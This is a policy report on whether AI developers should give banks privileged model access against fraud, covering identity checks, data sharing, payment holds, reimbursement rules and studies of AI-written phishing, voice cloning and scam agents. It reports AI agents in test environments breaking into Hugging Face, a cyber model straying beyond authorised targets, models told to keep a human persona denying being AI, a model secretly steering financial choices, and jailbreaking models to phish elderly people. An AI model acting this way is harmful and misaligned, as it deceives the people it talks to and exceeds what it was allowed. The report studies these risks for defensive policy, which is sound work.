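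Supporters of a head start for defenders draw the opposite conclusion from the same observation. The two sides disagree about whether restricting access delays attackers. If attackers can get an equivalent model elsewhere, the restriction burdens only defenders. If they cannot, lifting it gives them a new model before most banks are ready to use it. Baloo advises security chiefs to assume that their adversaries already have capable models. That is prudent for a bank, but a developer cannot use it to judge whether its newest model would make those adversaries stronger.

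The best example for her side comes from July 2026, when AI agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Hugging Face's investigators tried to analyse the attack with a commercial model, but its safeguards blocked them. ORF America's *Why OpenAI's Hugging Face Hack is Part of a Wider Problem* describes how they switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing laboratory Z.ai. They ran it on their own machines, so no outside company could filter their requests, and the logs, which contained stolen passwords, stayed in-house.

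A fraud team would value that privacy because bank records and victims' messages are at least as sensitive as server logs. Refusals are less of a concern unless the team wants the model to write a scam, since public models will already read transactions and messages for any user.

Open-weight models also give defenders some independence from the developers, and they can be cheaper, especially for large-scale work. At Anthropic's price of $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview, a platform that screened a billion 100-token messages a day would pay $2.5 million a day. That is too expensive for this kind of screening, and a small model on the platform's own hardware might do the job just as well. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* similarly argues that, in security, small models inside well-designed systems could produce results like those of Mythos for less money.

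Researchers can also examine an open-weight model closely, and nobody can withdraw or change it without warning. Red Hat argues that relying on a handful of closed providers concentrates risk, and Baloo wants security chiefs to treat that reliance as a supply problem. A bank that screens payments for fraud with a developer's model has to retest its system whenever the developer replaces the model, and it may have to explain to a regulator why the system blocked a particular customer. Both tasks are easier with a fixed copy of an open-weight model. Hugging Face and Red Hat have a commercial interest in this argument because their businesses rely on openly available models and software, but banks worried about dependence on suppliers long before AI.

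Joshua Saxe also opposes restrictions. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, he warns that they will make it harder for start-ups and independent researchers to develop new defences. Small companies supply much of the technology that banks use against fraud, so the warning probably applies to fraud prevention too.

### What an identity check proves

An identity check can establish that a document is genuine and that the person holding it matches the photograph, but not what that person intends to do. This weakness matters more for fraud than for hacking, because passing identity checks is already part of the work of the people the developer wants to exclude. They open bank accounts with invented identities and fabricated camera images. Banks have legal duties to stop them and years of practice, so an AI developer is unlikely to do much better.

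Criminals could also pass identity checks with real identities. They recruit people with clean records to open mule accounts, and could recruit them to apply for a model in the same way. OpenAI has tried to limit this kind of abuse in its general check on organisations, which dates from 2025. Biometric Update reported that one identity document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. That limit would slow down a person with one passport more than a large criminal network such as the one in Bitdefender's *OpenAI shuts down ChatGPT accounts used by organized scam networks*. Investigators found signs of human trafficking in that network, and a gang that controls its workers may well control their passports too.

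Physical security keys make it much harder for a criminal to steal an honest user's approved account, but they don't stop a dishonest user who obtained approval himself. The check itself can also go wrong. OpenAI has apologised for a technical error in its verification process, removed access from the affected Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again.

Identity checks are more reliable for established institutions than for new ones. A developer can look up a bank in a regulator's register, call it on a published number and require an official email address. A fraudster would find it very difficult to apply as JPMorgan Chase, and much easier to apply as a new two-person company that sells scam detection. A wide programme is supposed to include newcomers of this kind, but the check is least reliable for them. The institutions it verifies most reliably would probably have been admitted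 to a small programme anyway.

After granting a user access, the developer has to judge them by their requests. In software security, it can at least ask who owns the system under attack and whether the owner agreed. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the targets that a researcher has authorised. Riley reports that, without extra safety instructions, it went outside those targets in 0.07 per cent of test runs, compared with 5.51 per cent for its predecessor. Fraud has no such boundary, because a message claiming to be from a grandson in trouble could go to any grandparent, and the model cannot check whether the recipient has agreed to take part in a test.

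An analyst and a scammer may use a model differently over several weeks, so monitoring would probably catch careless scammers and inconvenience some honest analysts. The networks in OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) used ChatGPT to help with scripts, impersonation, translation and conversations with victims. A scammer in the middle of a conversation pastes in each reply and asks what to write next, whereas an analyst building a training set usually requests a large batch of messages and then stops. But a careful scammer could also request a batch and use it on a platform the developer cannot see, and an analyst working on a live case might paste in a real victim's messages and look much like a scammer.

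### Ten thousand scam conversations

Suppose a bank is training a detector to read the messages behind a suspicious payment when a customer agrees to share them. It wants 10,000 realistic scam conversations, but real ones are hard to collect because many victims are ashamed or have deleted the messages. The bank needs an AI model to write investment, romance and purchase scams, each with many messages on both sides. It also needs honest conversations written by the same model, or the detector may learn to recognise AI-written text instead of deception.

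A public model would probably write some of these scam conversations. It might write a short, labelled example for staff training but refuse a long, persuasive one, or make the scammer too clumsy to be believable. The bank would have many weak examples and too few convincing ones, so its detector would miss the conversations that cost customers the most. The developer might also suspend the bank's account, since a request for thousands of scams looks suspicious. A scammer faces the same refusals but can avoid many of them by asking for a persona, a translation and a friendly reply separately. Each request looks innocent, and the developer can ban him only after noticing the pattern.

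With verified access, the answer depends on who wrote the rules. Daybreak relaxes refusals for cybersecurity, and OpenAI's 95.0 per cent completion rate comes from requests about attacks on software, so it doesn't show how the model would respond to a request for romance scams. The bank could argue that its detector is defensive research. OpenAI could reply that 10,000 finished scripts are actionable assistance for abuse, because a criminal could use them unchanged. A programme designed for fraud could allow the work under conditions such as named staff, stored logs and secure storage for the results. It would also attract fake detection companies and dishonest employees, who could get in one order the scripts that a scammer now has to assemble in pieces. They would keep the scripts even if the developer found out and closed the account.

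An open-weight model would let the bank do the whole job on its own computers. The bank could show the model real customer complaints without sending them to anyone, and its engineers could retrain the model if it refused. Criminals can do the same, and no developer can see their requests or cut them off. But the bank's use of the model does not make the model more available to criminals. The added danger is that somebody steals the finished collection, which the bank would have to guard whichever model it used.

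Price is not much of an obstacle. If each conversation ran to 2,000 tokens, the full set would cost $2,500 even at the $125 per million output tokens that Anthropic set for Mythos Preview. Quality matters more. The detector has to recognise what criminals send now, and they write with models they can get, so conversations from an open-weight model may resemble current scams more closely than those from a restricted model that no criminal has used. The restricted model would be more useful for testing whether the detector will still work next year. A few hundred conversations might be enough for that test, and the developer could run it itself.

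### How hard it is to police a wide programme

Supporters of limiting access to a small group reply that a developer cannot supervise thousands of users as closely as fifty. OpenAI writes in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse", and it relies on other safeguards as well. A larger programme is more likely to include a dishonest member. If one approved organisation in 500 were dishonest, the chance of having at least one in the programme would be about 33 per cent with 200 members and about 98 per cent with 2,000. The true rate is unknown, and it would probably be higher in a wide programme because the newcomers are harder to check.

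Defenders of wide access answer that verified users give up privacy in return for fewer refusals. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's expanded programme as such an exchange. The exchange works only if the developer can see what users do, and OpenAI acknowledges that it may see less when users reach its models through another company's platform. Someone also has to review suspicious cases. Reviewers can use a known target or malicious code as evidence of hacking, but to identify fraud they would have to guess who had requested a love letter or investment advice.

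The difficulty of policing members matters more when a single dishonest member could do more harm. In cybersecurity, one criminal with an unrestricted model could attack software that millions of people use. In fraud, many scammers already write convincing messages with public models, and a criminal with an unrestricted model might have only a small advantage over them. Policing is therefore a weaker objection to wide access for fraud, at least with present models. The objection would be much stronger if a new model were far better at winning a stranger's trust.

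Most defenders would not need direct access to the model. More than 35 products and services from OpenAI's partners already use Daybreak models for security. If small banks bought scam detectors built the same way, the developer would have to supervise a few suppliers instead of thousands of banks.

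## The case that fraud defence needs data, delays and liability more than models

In April 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of leading American banks to discuss Claude Mythos Preview. They were worried that a model so good at finding software flaws could threaten the financial system. Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard Kennedy School fellow who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues in *The Mythos meeting focused on the wrong AI risk to banks* (2026) that this concern was justified but too narrow. She argues that fraudsters do not need a new model, because they use widely available AI to persuade customers to pay instead of breaking into the bank.

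If she is right, keeping restricted models from criminals or giving them to banks would do little to prevent most fraud. The Arup fraud, which took place more than two years before Project Glasswing, fits her description.

Wagman wants banks to detect fraud in real time with AI, combine their data on fraud, money laundering and customer behaviour, and share warning signs with one another. She also wants them to be able to step in at the moment of payment, even when the customer has approved it. None of this obviously requires a model that the public lacks. She gives no source for her forecast that losses will run to trillions of dollars, but her argument does not depend on it.

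### Sharing signals

A signal is a piece of data that one company has linked to a scam, such as a phone number, a web address or a bank account. Suppose a social media platform removes a fake investment adviser and passes on the account number he gave his victims. A bank can then block its customers' payments to that account, and the bank that holds the account can freeze it. Without the signal, each company sees only part of the scam. As the House Financial Services Committee describes it, the bank sees the payment but not the messages that led to it, while the phone company sees the call but not where the money went.

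Companies already have many ways to share fraud signals. The Aspen Institute's *Scaling Scam Prevention Through Shared Intelligence* examines 12 private exchanges in the United States. Meta runs one that swaps signals with banks, retailers and phone companies. Early Warning Services, the company behind the Zelle payment network, gives banks a risk score before they send a payment and tells a receiving bank when someone has reported an incoming payment as a scam. But only four of the 12 exchanges work across industries, and some members pay to join but neither contribute data nor answer requests for it.

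Legal concerns are a large part of the reason companies don't share more fraud data. If banks used a shared database to decide who may open an account, its operator could count as a consumer reporting agency, with strict duties and a risk of lawsuits. Yet refusing accounts to money mules is one of the best uses for such a database. Banks also worry about competition law, and one phone industry representative told the House Financial Services Committee that regulators had fined companies for sharing information. One company spent more than six months negotiating a single privacy agreement.

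In June 2026, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, removed one of these obstacles. It confirmed that financial institutions can share information about many kinds of fraud under a provision written for money laundering and terrorism. The provision covers sharing among financial institutions, so it does not settle what a platform or phone company may tell a bank.

Britain has had similar trouble. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) reports that efforts to make data sharing compulsory have stalled. (APP, or authorised push payment, is the British term for the payments in authorised payment fraud.) A data exchange becomes useful only when most firms take part, and small firms may pay more to join than they expect to gain.

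It is hard to say how much money data sharing saves. The Aspen Institute found no standard way to measure this and suggests counting closed accounts and blocked scammers. Those counts would measure how active an exchange is, but not how much its members' customers lose. The institute's funders include Zelle and Plaid, whose services are among the 12. The case for sharing therefore rests mostly on reasoning, and on the fact that almost every company the House committee consulted asked for more of it.

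### Slowing payments down

Jagtiani and colleagues argue that banks should focus more on gaining time than on predicting fraud perfectly. A bank can pause a transfer and call the customer before it is sure that the payment is a scam. They see the main value of AI as detecting uncertainty early enough for a person to step in. They suggest that a bank run several different models and treat disagreement between them as a reason to pause.

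The models have to be different for this to work. In 2021 Zillow, an American property company, bought houses using several models trained on the same data. The models all overestimated prices together, and the home-buying business lost $881 million that year. Banks that relied on the same restricted model could have a similar problem, because a scam that got past one bank would probably get past the others.

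The paper's evidence for delays is weak. British losses to authorised fraud fell by 2 per cent in 2024, and the number of cases fell by 20 per cent, after banks invested in detection and intervention. But the banks changed several things at once, so the falls can't be credited to delays alone. A better argument for acting before the money leaves is that little of it is recovered afterwards. Frontier Economics found that sending firms had recovered only 16 per cent of the value of reimbursable British claims.

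A delay also has to work when the scammer is telling the victim how to get around it. Barry Heitin, a retired American lawyer, lost $740,000 to criminals who convinced him that he was helping a law enforcement investigation. When his financial adviser expressed doubts, the criminals told him to move his savings to another brokerage. Moore's *Stopping Advance-Payment Scams in Advance* uses this case to argue that customers should restrict their own accounts before anyone tries to deceive them.

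Under his proposal, which he presented at a security workshop in March 2025, a customer would make three choices when opening an account:

- a threshold, perhaps $10,000 or $15,000, above which the safeguards apply
- a delay of between 24 hours and 30 days for larger payments
- a trusted contact whom the bank tells about the payment, and who might have to approve it

The customer could not change these settings while a large payment was waiting. This is important because a scammer can persuade a victim to ignore a warning, but even a persuaded victim has no power to lift the restriction.

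Moore calculates from complaints to the FBI that Americans lost an average of $5.1 billion a year between 2021 and 2023 to the types of scam his safeguards might stop. The mean loss was about $34,000, well above his suggested threshold. His list excludes business email compromise, so the plan would have done little for Arup. It would also miss many smaller scams, and lowering the threshold would delay many more legitimate payments.

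A more serious objection, raised by members of the workshop audience, is that an abusive partner could insist on being the trusted contact, then block the money a victim needed to leave. Moore suggests that a professional firm could take the role instead. The plan is untested, and he expects some scammers to split payments into smaller sums or wait out the delay. He regards that as a partial success because it gives the victim longer to notice.

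Singapore has tried a simpler version. Since 15 October 2025, its major banks have had to act when transfers within 24 hours total more than half the balance of an account that held at least S$50,000. According to OCBC's customer page, *Shared Responsibility Framework*, the bank rejects such transfers or holds them for 24 hours, and customers cannot opt out. Customers also cannot approve a recipient in advance, though the Association of Banks in Singapore's *FAQs on Banks' Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025) lists exemptions such as standing instructions and many bill payments.

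Fintech News Singapore reported a customer's complaint about a hold on a transfer to their own account elsewhere. MAS, the financial regulator, accepts in its *Written Reply to Singapore Parliamentary Questions on the Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) that the rule has inconvenienced honest customers, and adds that even sophisticated systems struggle to tell a payment made under deception from an ordinary one.

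The results are encouraging but hard to interpret. Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports that scam losses fell by 17.9 per cent in the first half of 2026, and that cases involving S$100,000 or more fell by 24.5 per cent. The steeper fall in large cases is what one would expect if the hold on large transfers worked. However, the police also credit other measures, including orders to Apple, Google and Meta to combat impersonation. Singapore Police Force's *Scams and Cybercrime Fell by Almost a Quarter in 2025* (2026) also reports that scams and cybercrime had already fallen by 24.8 per cent in 2025, although the hold was in force for only the last eleven weeks of that year.

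American law makes some delays difficult. A bank that receives a wire transfer must generally let the customer use the money by the next business day, and the exceptions that allow a longer hold apply only to cheques. A bank that suspects a mule account may therefore have to release the money before it finishes investigating. The House Financial Services Committee supports a bill that would let banks hold wired funds when they suspect fraud.

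### Making banks pay in Britain

A bank that does not bear fraud losses has little financial reason to annoy customers by delaying their payments. Britain changed this on 7 October 2024, when it made banks and other payment firms liable for most authorised payment fraud against consumers. The sending firm must normally repay the victim within five business days, up to £85,000, and the receiving firm pays half. The sending firm can deduct up to £100, and it can refuse a customer who was not careful enough, unless the customer was vulnerable. The rule does not cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or most transfers between a customer's own accounts.

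The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) introduced the rule and commissioned Frontier Economics to evaluate its first year. The consultancy found that the monthly value of these scams was about 21 per cent lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The share of losses that victims got back rose from 54 to 65 per cent. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their size cut their rates by between 52 and 94 per cent, while none of the five that had received the least cut theirs by more than 23 per cent.

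Liability gave one firm a reason to use better models. By its own account, the firm faced a large new cost under the rule because it had not belonged to an earlier voluntary scheme for repaying victims, so its chief executive led a review of its defences. The firm bought or built new machine-learning models, began to hold risky payments, monitored incoming money more closely and rewrote its warnings. It reported losses about 50 per cent lower than it had forecast.

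The rule applied to every firm at once, so there is no comparison group. Firms with unusually high fraud rates in one year might also have improved somewhat without the rule. Frontier Economics concludes that the rule caused at least part of the fall but cannot say how much. The PSR was less careful when it announced the findings, and attributed the whole £73 million to its policy.

The fall also seems to contradict the rise in authorised losses that UK Finance reported for 2025, mainly because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim pays. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many claims closed in 2025 probably concern payments made before the rule began. But the evaluation included only scams reported within six months, so it cannot show whether investment scams, the most expensive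 kind, have fallen.

The early fall in fraud may not have lasted. Reimbursements reached £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the highest since the rule began, according to the PSR (2026). Some of that may also come from old scams, though, and the rule was partly meant to increase payments to victims.

Opponents of reimbursement, including the House Financial Services Committee, expect customers to become careless if the bank will repay them. The committee adds that some customers would invent scams and share the money with criminals. British firms have rejected only about 3 per cent of claims because the customer was not careful enough, and even fewer because the claim was false. These low rates are weaker evidence against the argument than they appear, because firms told Frontier Economics that the standard of caution was hard to apply, and some suspected more false claims than they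 could prove. Only 24 per cent of consumers knew about the rule in January 2025, and people who have never heard of a refund are unlikely to become careless because of it, so carelessness could still increase as the rule becomes better known.

Criminals may have moved to payments that the rule does not cover, which could cancel most of the gain. Losses on transfers abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, and losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, although the cryptocurrency increase began before the rule. Firms spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year because of the policy, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If scams that victims are slow to report fell as much as the others, the benefit is £18 million higher. Even with that addition, if the whole £39 million rise in losses abroad was displacement,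 the result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still thinks the policy was worthwhile, since fraud would probably have grown without it.

### Liability in Singapore and Australia

The British rule applies only to payment firms, even though 69 per cent of cases and 30 per cent of losses start on online platforms. Platforms can therefore leave payment firms to cover the losses from scams that the platforms failed to remove. Singapore and Australia have spread responsibility more widely, but they make a company pay only if it failed to meet its duties.

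Under Singapore's framework for certain phishing scams, a bank or phone company may have to share a victim's loss if it failed in a specific duty, such as holding a suspicious transfer (Tham, 2024, *Banks and telcos to be accountable to victims of scams*). A bank that followed every rule could owe nothing. This gives companies a clear list of things to do, but less reason to try anything beyond it.

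Australia's Scams Prevention Framework requires banks, phone companies and digital platforms to take "reasonable steps" against scams. Industry codes will define those steps, according to Financier Worldwide's *Australia’s world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation*. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin reports that penalties can reach A$50 million per breach and that victims can sue. Draft rules would require refunds of verified losses below A$3,000 without a full investigation. The framework also makes intelligence sharing compulsory, according to Insurance Business' *AFCA gets the job as Australia’s scams dispute authority*. Britain does not require it.

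The Australian law has no results yet. It took effect in February 2025, but most of its duties begin on 31 March 2027, according to the *Scams Prevention Framework* page from ASIC, the regulator responsible for the banks.

### What American policy bodies ask for

The House Financial Services Committee's July 2026 report makes 16 recommendations, none of which is for developers to give fraud defenders earlier or stronger access to a model. The committee wants better coordination between agencies, sanctions on scam operators, more prosecutions and a single system for reporting fraud. It also wants platforms to verify their advertisers, phone companies to block more scam messages, and Congress to remove legal barriers to sharing signals and delaying payments. It does not recommend that banks reimburse victims of authorised fraud. Some companies it consulted argued that platforms and phone companies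 should bear legal responsibility similar to the banks', especially for fraudulent advertisements that earn the platform money.

The eleventh recommendation, that agencies and companies adopt AI tools, comes closest to model access. It includes support for a bill for a pilot programme to help small banks obtain new fraud-prevention technology. The programme would help them catch up with larger banks and would not require a model that criminals lack. The next recommendation is that Congress and regulators find out how well such technology works, which suggests that they do not yet know.

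The Aspen Institute's brief also does not mention model access. It recommends that companies agree on definitions, work out which signals are useful to others and protect customers' privacy. Because the brief is about data sharing, the omission shows little. The same omission in the House report is better evidence, since that report covers fraud as a whole and appeared three months after Mythos had alarmed the Treasury and the Federal Reserve. People who work on fraud do not seem to regard access to unreleased models as a priority, though they may not have considered what they could do with it.

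### What a better model could add

Supporters of privileged access can reply that these remedies are slow. Britain's regulator was consulting on authorised fraud in 2021, settled the reimbursement rule in December 2023 and brought it into force ten months later. Australian companies will have had more than two years between the law's passage and the start of most of their duties. A developer can admit a bank to a programme in weeks, without new legislation. However, a reimbursement rule stays in force when another developer releases a similar model, and a bank can introduce some payment delays without any change in the law.

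They can also argue that models, data and delays work better together. Suppose a bank pauses 1,000 payments a day, and 900 of them are genuine. A model that halved the false alarms without missing any scams would avoid delaying 450 genuine payments a day. The bank could use the time saved to check smaller payments, which a fixed threshold like Singapore's lets through. Shared data would also help the model, because it can detect a chain of mule accounts more easily with data on transfers at several banks. The House Financial Services Committee makes the same point, and warns that banks cannot use these tools fully until the law on sharing is clearer.

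This is a good argument for better models in banks, but a weaker one for restricted models, because banks can already use public models to look for suspicious payments. If a bank cannot see the scammer's messages or the receiving account, a stronger model will not give it that information.

But Wagman's argument concerns the AI that criminals have now. Privileged access would be more useful against a future model that could keep a victim convinced during a 24-hour hold, or prepare the victim for the bank's questions. British banks have specialist staff who try to "break the spell" by talking to customers before they pay. With early access, a bank could test these staff's methods against the new model, with volunteers playing the victims.

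A bank is more likely to take the trouble to use privileged model access if it has to pay for the fraud. A British bank that ignored the offer would have to pay for the scams it missed. American banks don't have to refund payments that customers authorised, though most regard scams as a serious risk to their reputation.

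## What stronger models do for fraudsters, banks, platforms and police

How much a better model would save a bank that has to pay for fraud depends partly on how much the same progress helps criminals. Researchers have tested AI-written scams on thousands of real people, though for ethical reasons they count clicks and app downloads rather than stolen money. Tests of fraud detection have relied more on artificial data, because banks cannot easily share their customers' records.

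### Phishing emails

Phishing messages trick people into clicking a link or giving away information, and spear phishing tailors the message to one person. AI caught up with human writers quickly. In an early experiment with 112 participants, up to 44 per cent clicked on emails written by GPT-4, while up to 79 per cent clicked on emails by people who used psychological manipulation techniques. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes a later test on 101 people recruited around universities, who thought they had signed up for targeted marketing. One model researched each person online and another, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the email. These emails drew clicks from 54 per cent of recipients, the same as emails by human experts, while ordinary spam drew 12 per cent.

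The comparison somewhat favored the AI, because the experts wrote a single email for their whole group of about 25 people while the AI wrote a different one for each person. The click rates also come from 2024 models, although they appear unchanged in the 2026 journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues.

In a much larger experiment, success rates were lower and human-written emails clearly did better than model-written ones. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular phishing training. They used small open-weight models of at most 14 billion parameters, run on their own hardware. The models searched public web pages for information about each person, summarised what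 they found, picked a plausible fake sender and wrote the email.

| Type of email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by a human | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Generic, written by a human | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |

(The researchers give 10.0 per cent for the AI's personalised emails because they divided by emails sent. The table divides by emails delivered throughout.)

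The advantage of personalisation is probably smaller than the table suggests. Everyone who received a personalised email had some public information online, whereas most recipients of the generic ones had none. Among 600 people who had public information but received a generic email, click rates ranged from 3.3 to 7.6 per cent. Among recipients of personalised emails, those with the longest online profiles clicked about half as often as the rest, perhaps because the models paraphrased long profiles into vague messages.

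Other features of the experiment mean it may understate the threat. The university had warned its staff about the exercise, and they had had similar training before. An unscrupulous attacker could also have used a better model. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports that AI-written phishing emails deceived 11 per cent of 108 senior volunteers.

### Cloned voices and automated conversations

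Voice cloning has been good enough to fool people for some time. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 people judged a mix of real speech and fakes from 138 speech-generation systems. They identified 71.2 per cent of the fakes, almost the same as the 72.9 per cent in a comparable test in 2021. Accuracy on real recordings fell from 72.7 to 64.1 per cent, so people now mistake real voices for fakes more often.

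Unlike a grandparent answering the phone, those listeners knew that some of the recordings were fake. On the phone, the clone mainly has to sound like the grandson. In an experiment described in *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), with clones of more than 200 speakers, listeners took the clone and the original for the same person about 80 per cent of the time and recognised a recording as AI-generated only about 60 per cent of the time. In a small test with scam calls, reported in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people did slightly worse than guessing when they sorted human voices from artificial ones, and those with security training got an average of 9.6 out of 16 clips wrong.

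Romance scams take weeks of conversation, so labour is a large part of the cost. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam compounds, most of them trafficked. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent looked for victims and won their trust. Senior staff then took over to extract the money. All 34 people the researchers asked about AI from late 2024 onwards said workers used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages.

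The researchers then tested whether AI could build trust on its own. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, without knowing that one was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The agent made typing errors, waited before replying and restarted conversations that had gone quiet. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About 46 per cent did so for the AI, compared with 18 per cent for the human, or roughly ten people compared with four. The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more, and one called its company "almost addictive".

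This is the most worrying of the experiments, but one of the smallest. The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, not professional scammers, and they recommended a different app than the AI did. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. Installing a free app is also a much smaller commitment than sending savings to a stranger. Still, the result shows that public models from early 2025 could keep up a false identity for a week with people who had no particular reason to suspect them.

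Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested something closer to investment fraud, with a far larger sample, in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They ran experiments on money, health and public policy with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the financial task, participants divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a safe fund and a risky one. Some then talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which secretly argued for one fund, while others read cards that favoured one. The model changed more people's minds than the cards did, and more of the people who talked to it staked some of a real bonus, worth about a dollar, on their chosen strategy.

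In some conversations the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as inducing fear or false urgency. In others they gave it only the hidden goal and told it not to deceive. The instructions to manipulate made the model no better at reversing people's choices in the financial task or at getting them to stake the bonus. A safeguard that blocks crude pressure might therefore do little against a model's polite arguments for a bad investment.

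### Whether stronger models make better scammers

None of these experiments compared a weaker and a stronger model on the same group of people, so the evidence on model strength is indirect. The clearest evidence comes from *When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025), which had 16 models attempt fraud on a simulated social network and found that models that were more capable in general tended to succeed more often. The best, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, succeeded in 60 to 64 per cent of conversations. But no human took part, and the same tactics may not deceive real people.

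In the phishing results, a human with seven minutes per target did more than twice as well as the small models, so models have some room to improve. In an informal trial by Czybik and colleagues, ChatGPT wrote better profiles of targets than their local models did. They treat the human click rate as an upper bound for stronger models, but a model could do better than one researcher with so little time per target.

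Other results suggest that success levels off as the tools improve. Listeners were about as good at spotting fake voices in 2026 as in 2021, even though the software had improved. Akbulut and colleagues cite large experiments by Hackenburg and others in which messages persuaded people mostly because they were rich in facts, with model size and personalisation mattering less. Those experiments concerned political argument, however, and a fraudster can invent whatever facts he needs.

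In the German figures, an email costs the attacker 3 cents and about 10 per cent of recipients click, so each click costs 30 cents. If a stronger model matched the human rate at the same price, a click would cost about 12 cents. This would matter little to a scammer with millions of addresses, who can get more clicks by sending more emails. It would matter much more to someone trying to deceive one of the 50 people at a company who can approve large transfers, because he cannot find more of them. At these rates, emailing all 50 would get him 12 clicks instead of five.

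Criminals can probably get most of what they need for mass-market fraud from models that anyone can use. The compound workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed said the main obstacle to automation was cost, because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for a model. That obstacle shrinks as ordinary models become cheaper, whether or not developers restrict their best ones. Some criminals have already automated part of the work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia and combined an automated chatbot with messages that workers drafted by hand in ChatGPT. The scam probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, according to Sophia (2026).

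Removing refusals would not help these criminals much either, because public models already provide the friendly conversation used in romance scams. That conversation looks harmless, so safeguards don't block it. Gressel and colleagues gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic a single instruction to keep up a human persona, then repeatedly asked each one whether it was an AI, and none said that it was.

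Compound managers still give the final stage, the demand for money, to their most experienced staff because it requires improvisation and a single mistake can waste weeks of work. A model that could handle this stage reliably with thousands of victims at once would significantly change what criminals can do.

### Banks

The best-documented tests of bank fraud detection used specialised models that learn from tables of payments, rather than frontier language models (the most capable general-purpose systems).

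In Project Hertha, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, and the Bank of England tested whether a payment system could help banks spot criminal accounts. A bank has full data on its own customers' transactions, while the payment system has limited data on transfers between all banks. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems* describes how the team generated a year of artificial British payments, with 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions, and planted 2,000 money-laundering schemes in the data. These schemes are relevant to fraud because scammers move their proceeds through the same kinds of mule accounts.

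Banks working alone identified 44 per cent of the illicit accounts, and adding risk scores from the payment system raised this to 49 per cent, a relative improvement of about 12 per cent. For types of scheme absent from the training data, the figure rose from 33 to 41 per cent. Since the models flagged 1 per cent of accounts and about 1 per cent were illicit, roughly half of the flagged accounts must have been legitimate even with the risk scores.

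Hertha also offers a rare direct comparison between an established model, XGBoost, and a newer, more sophisticated one, UniTTab. XGBoost combines many simple decision rules. UniTTab uses the transformer design behind language models, but learns from transaction records instead of text. With the payment system's data, using UniTTab instead of XGBoost raised the main accuracy score from 0.40 to 0.46, and from 0.10 to 0.23 on unfamiliar schemes. For a bank working alone on familiar schemes, UniTTab was no better.

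Labelled examples of past crime made a much bigger difference. Models trained on confirmed cases found 39 per cent of illicit accounts in the payment system's data, while models that only flagged unusual behaviour found 6 per cent. A bank with poor records of past cases would therefore gain more from improving them than from a better model. All of these figures come from invented criminals, whose methods the researchers based on expert advice, and real criminals may be harder to catch.

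Swift, the network banks use for international payment messages, ran a related trial with 13 institutions. They trained a shared model through federated learning, in which each bank trains the model on its own records without sharing them. FinTech Global's *Swift AI tests double fraud detection success* (2025) reports that, on 10 million artificial transactions, the shared model was twice as good at detecting known fraud as one trained on a single institution's data. The gain came from using data from more institutions rather than a stronger model. Swift planned to add more institutions before a second phase, according to Fintech News Singapore.

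There is much less evidence for using frontier language models in banks, and it comes largely from one case, in which Mythos Preview helped a Glasswing partner stop a wire transfer. Language models could plausibly be useful alongside the specialised ones, because they can read a customer's explanation for a payment, a supplier's email or an investigator's notes, none of which fits easily into a table of transactions.

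Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25 per cent of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of the legitimate ones. But the test included only 18 legitimate emails, too few to show that its false-alarm rate is low. A model that wrongly flagged one legitimate email in ten would still have about a 15 per cent chance of getting through 18 without an error. A bank that flagged legitimate payments at that rate would soon lose its customers.

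### Why false alarms matter so much

Fraud is rare, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and its detector catches 80 per cent of the frauds and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest payments. The detector would raise 800 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones.

| Detector | Frauds caught | False alarms | Alerts that are correct |
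|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, flags 1% of honest payments | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% |
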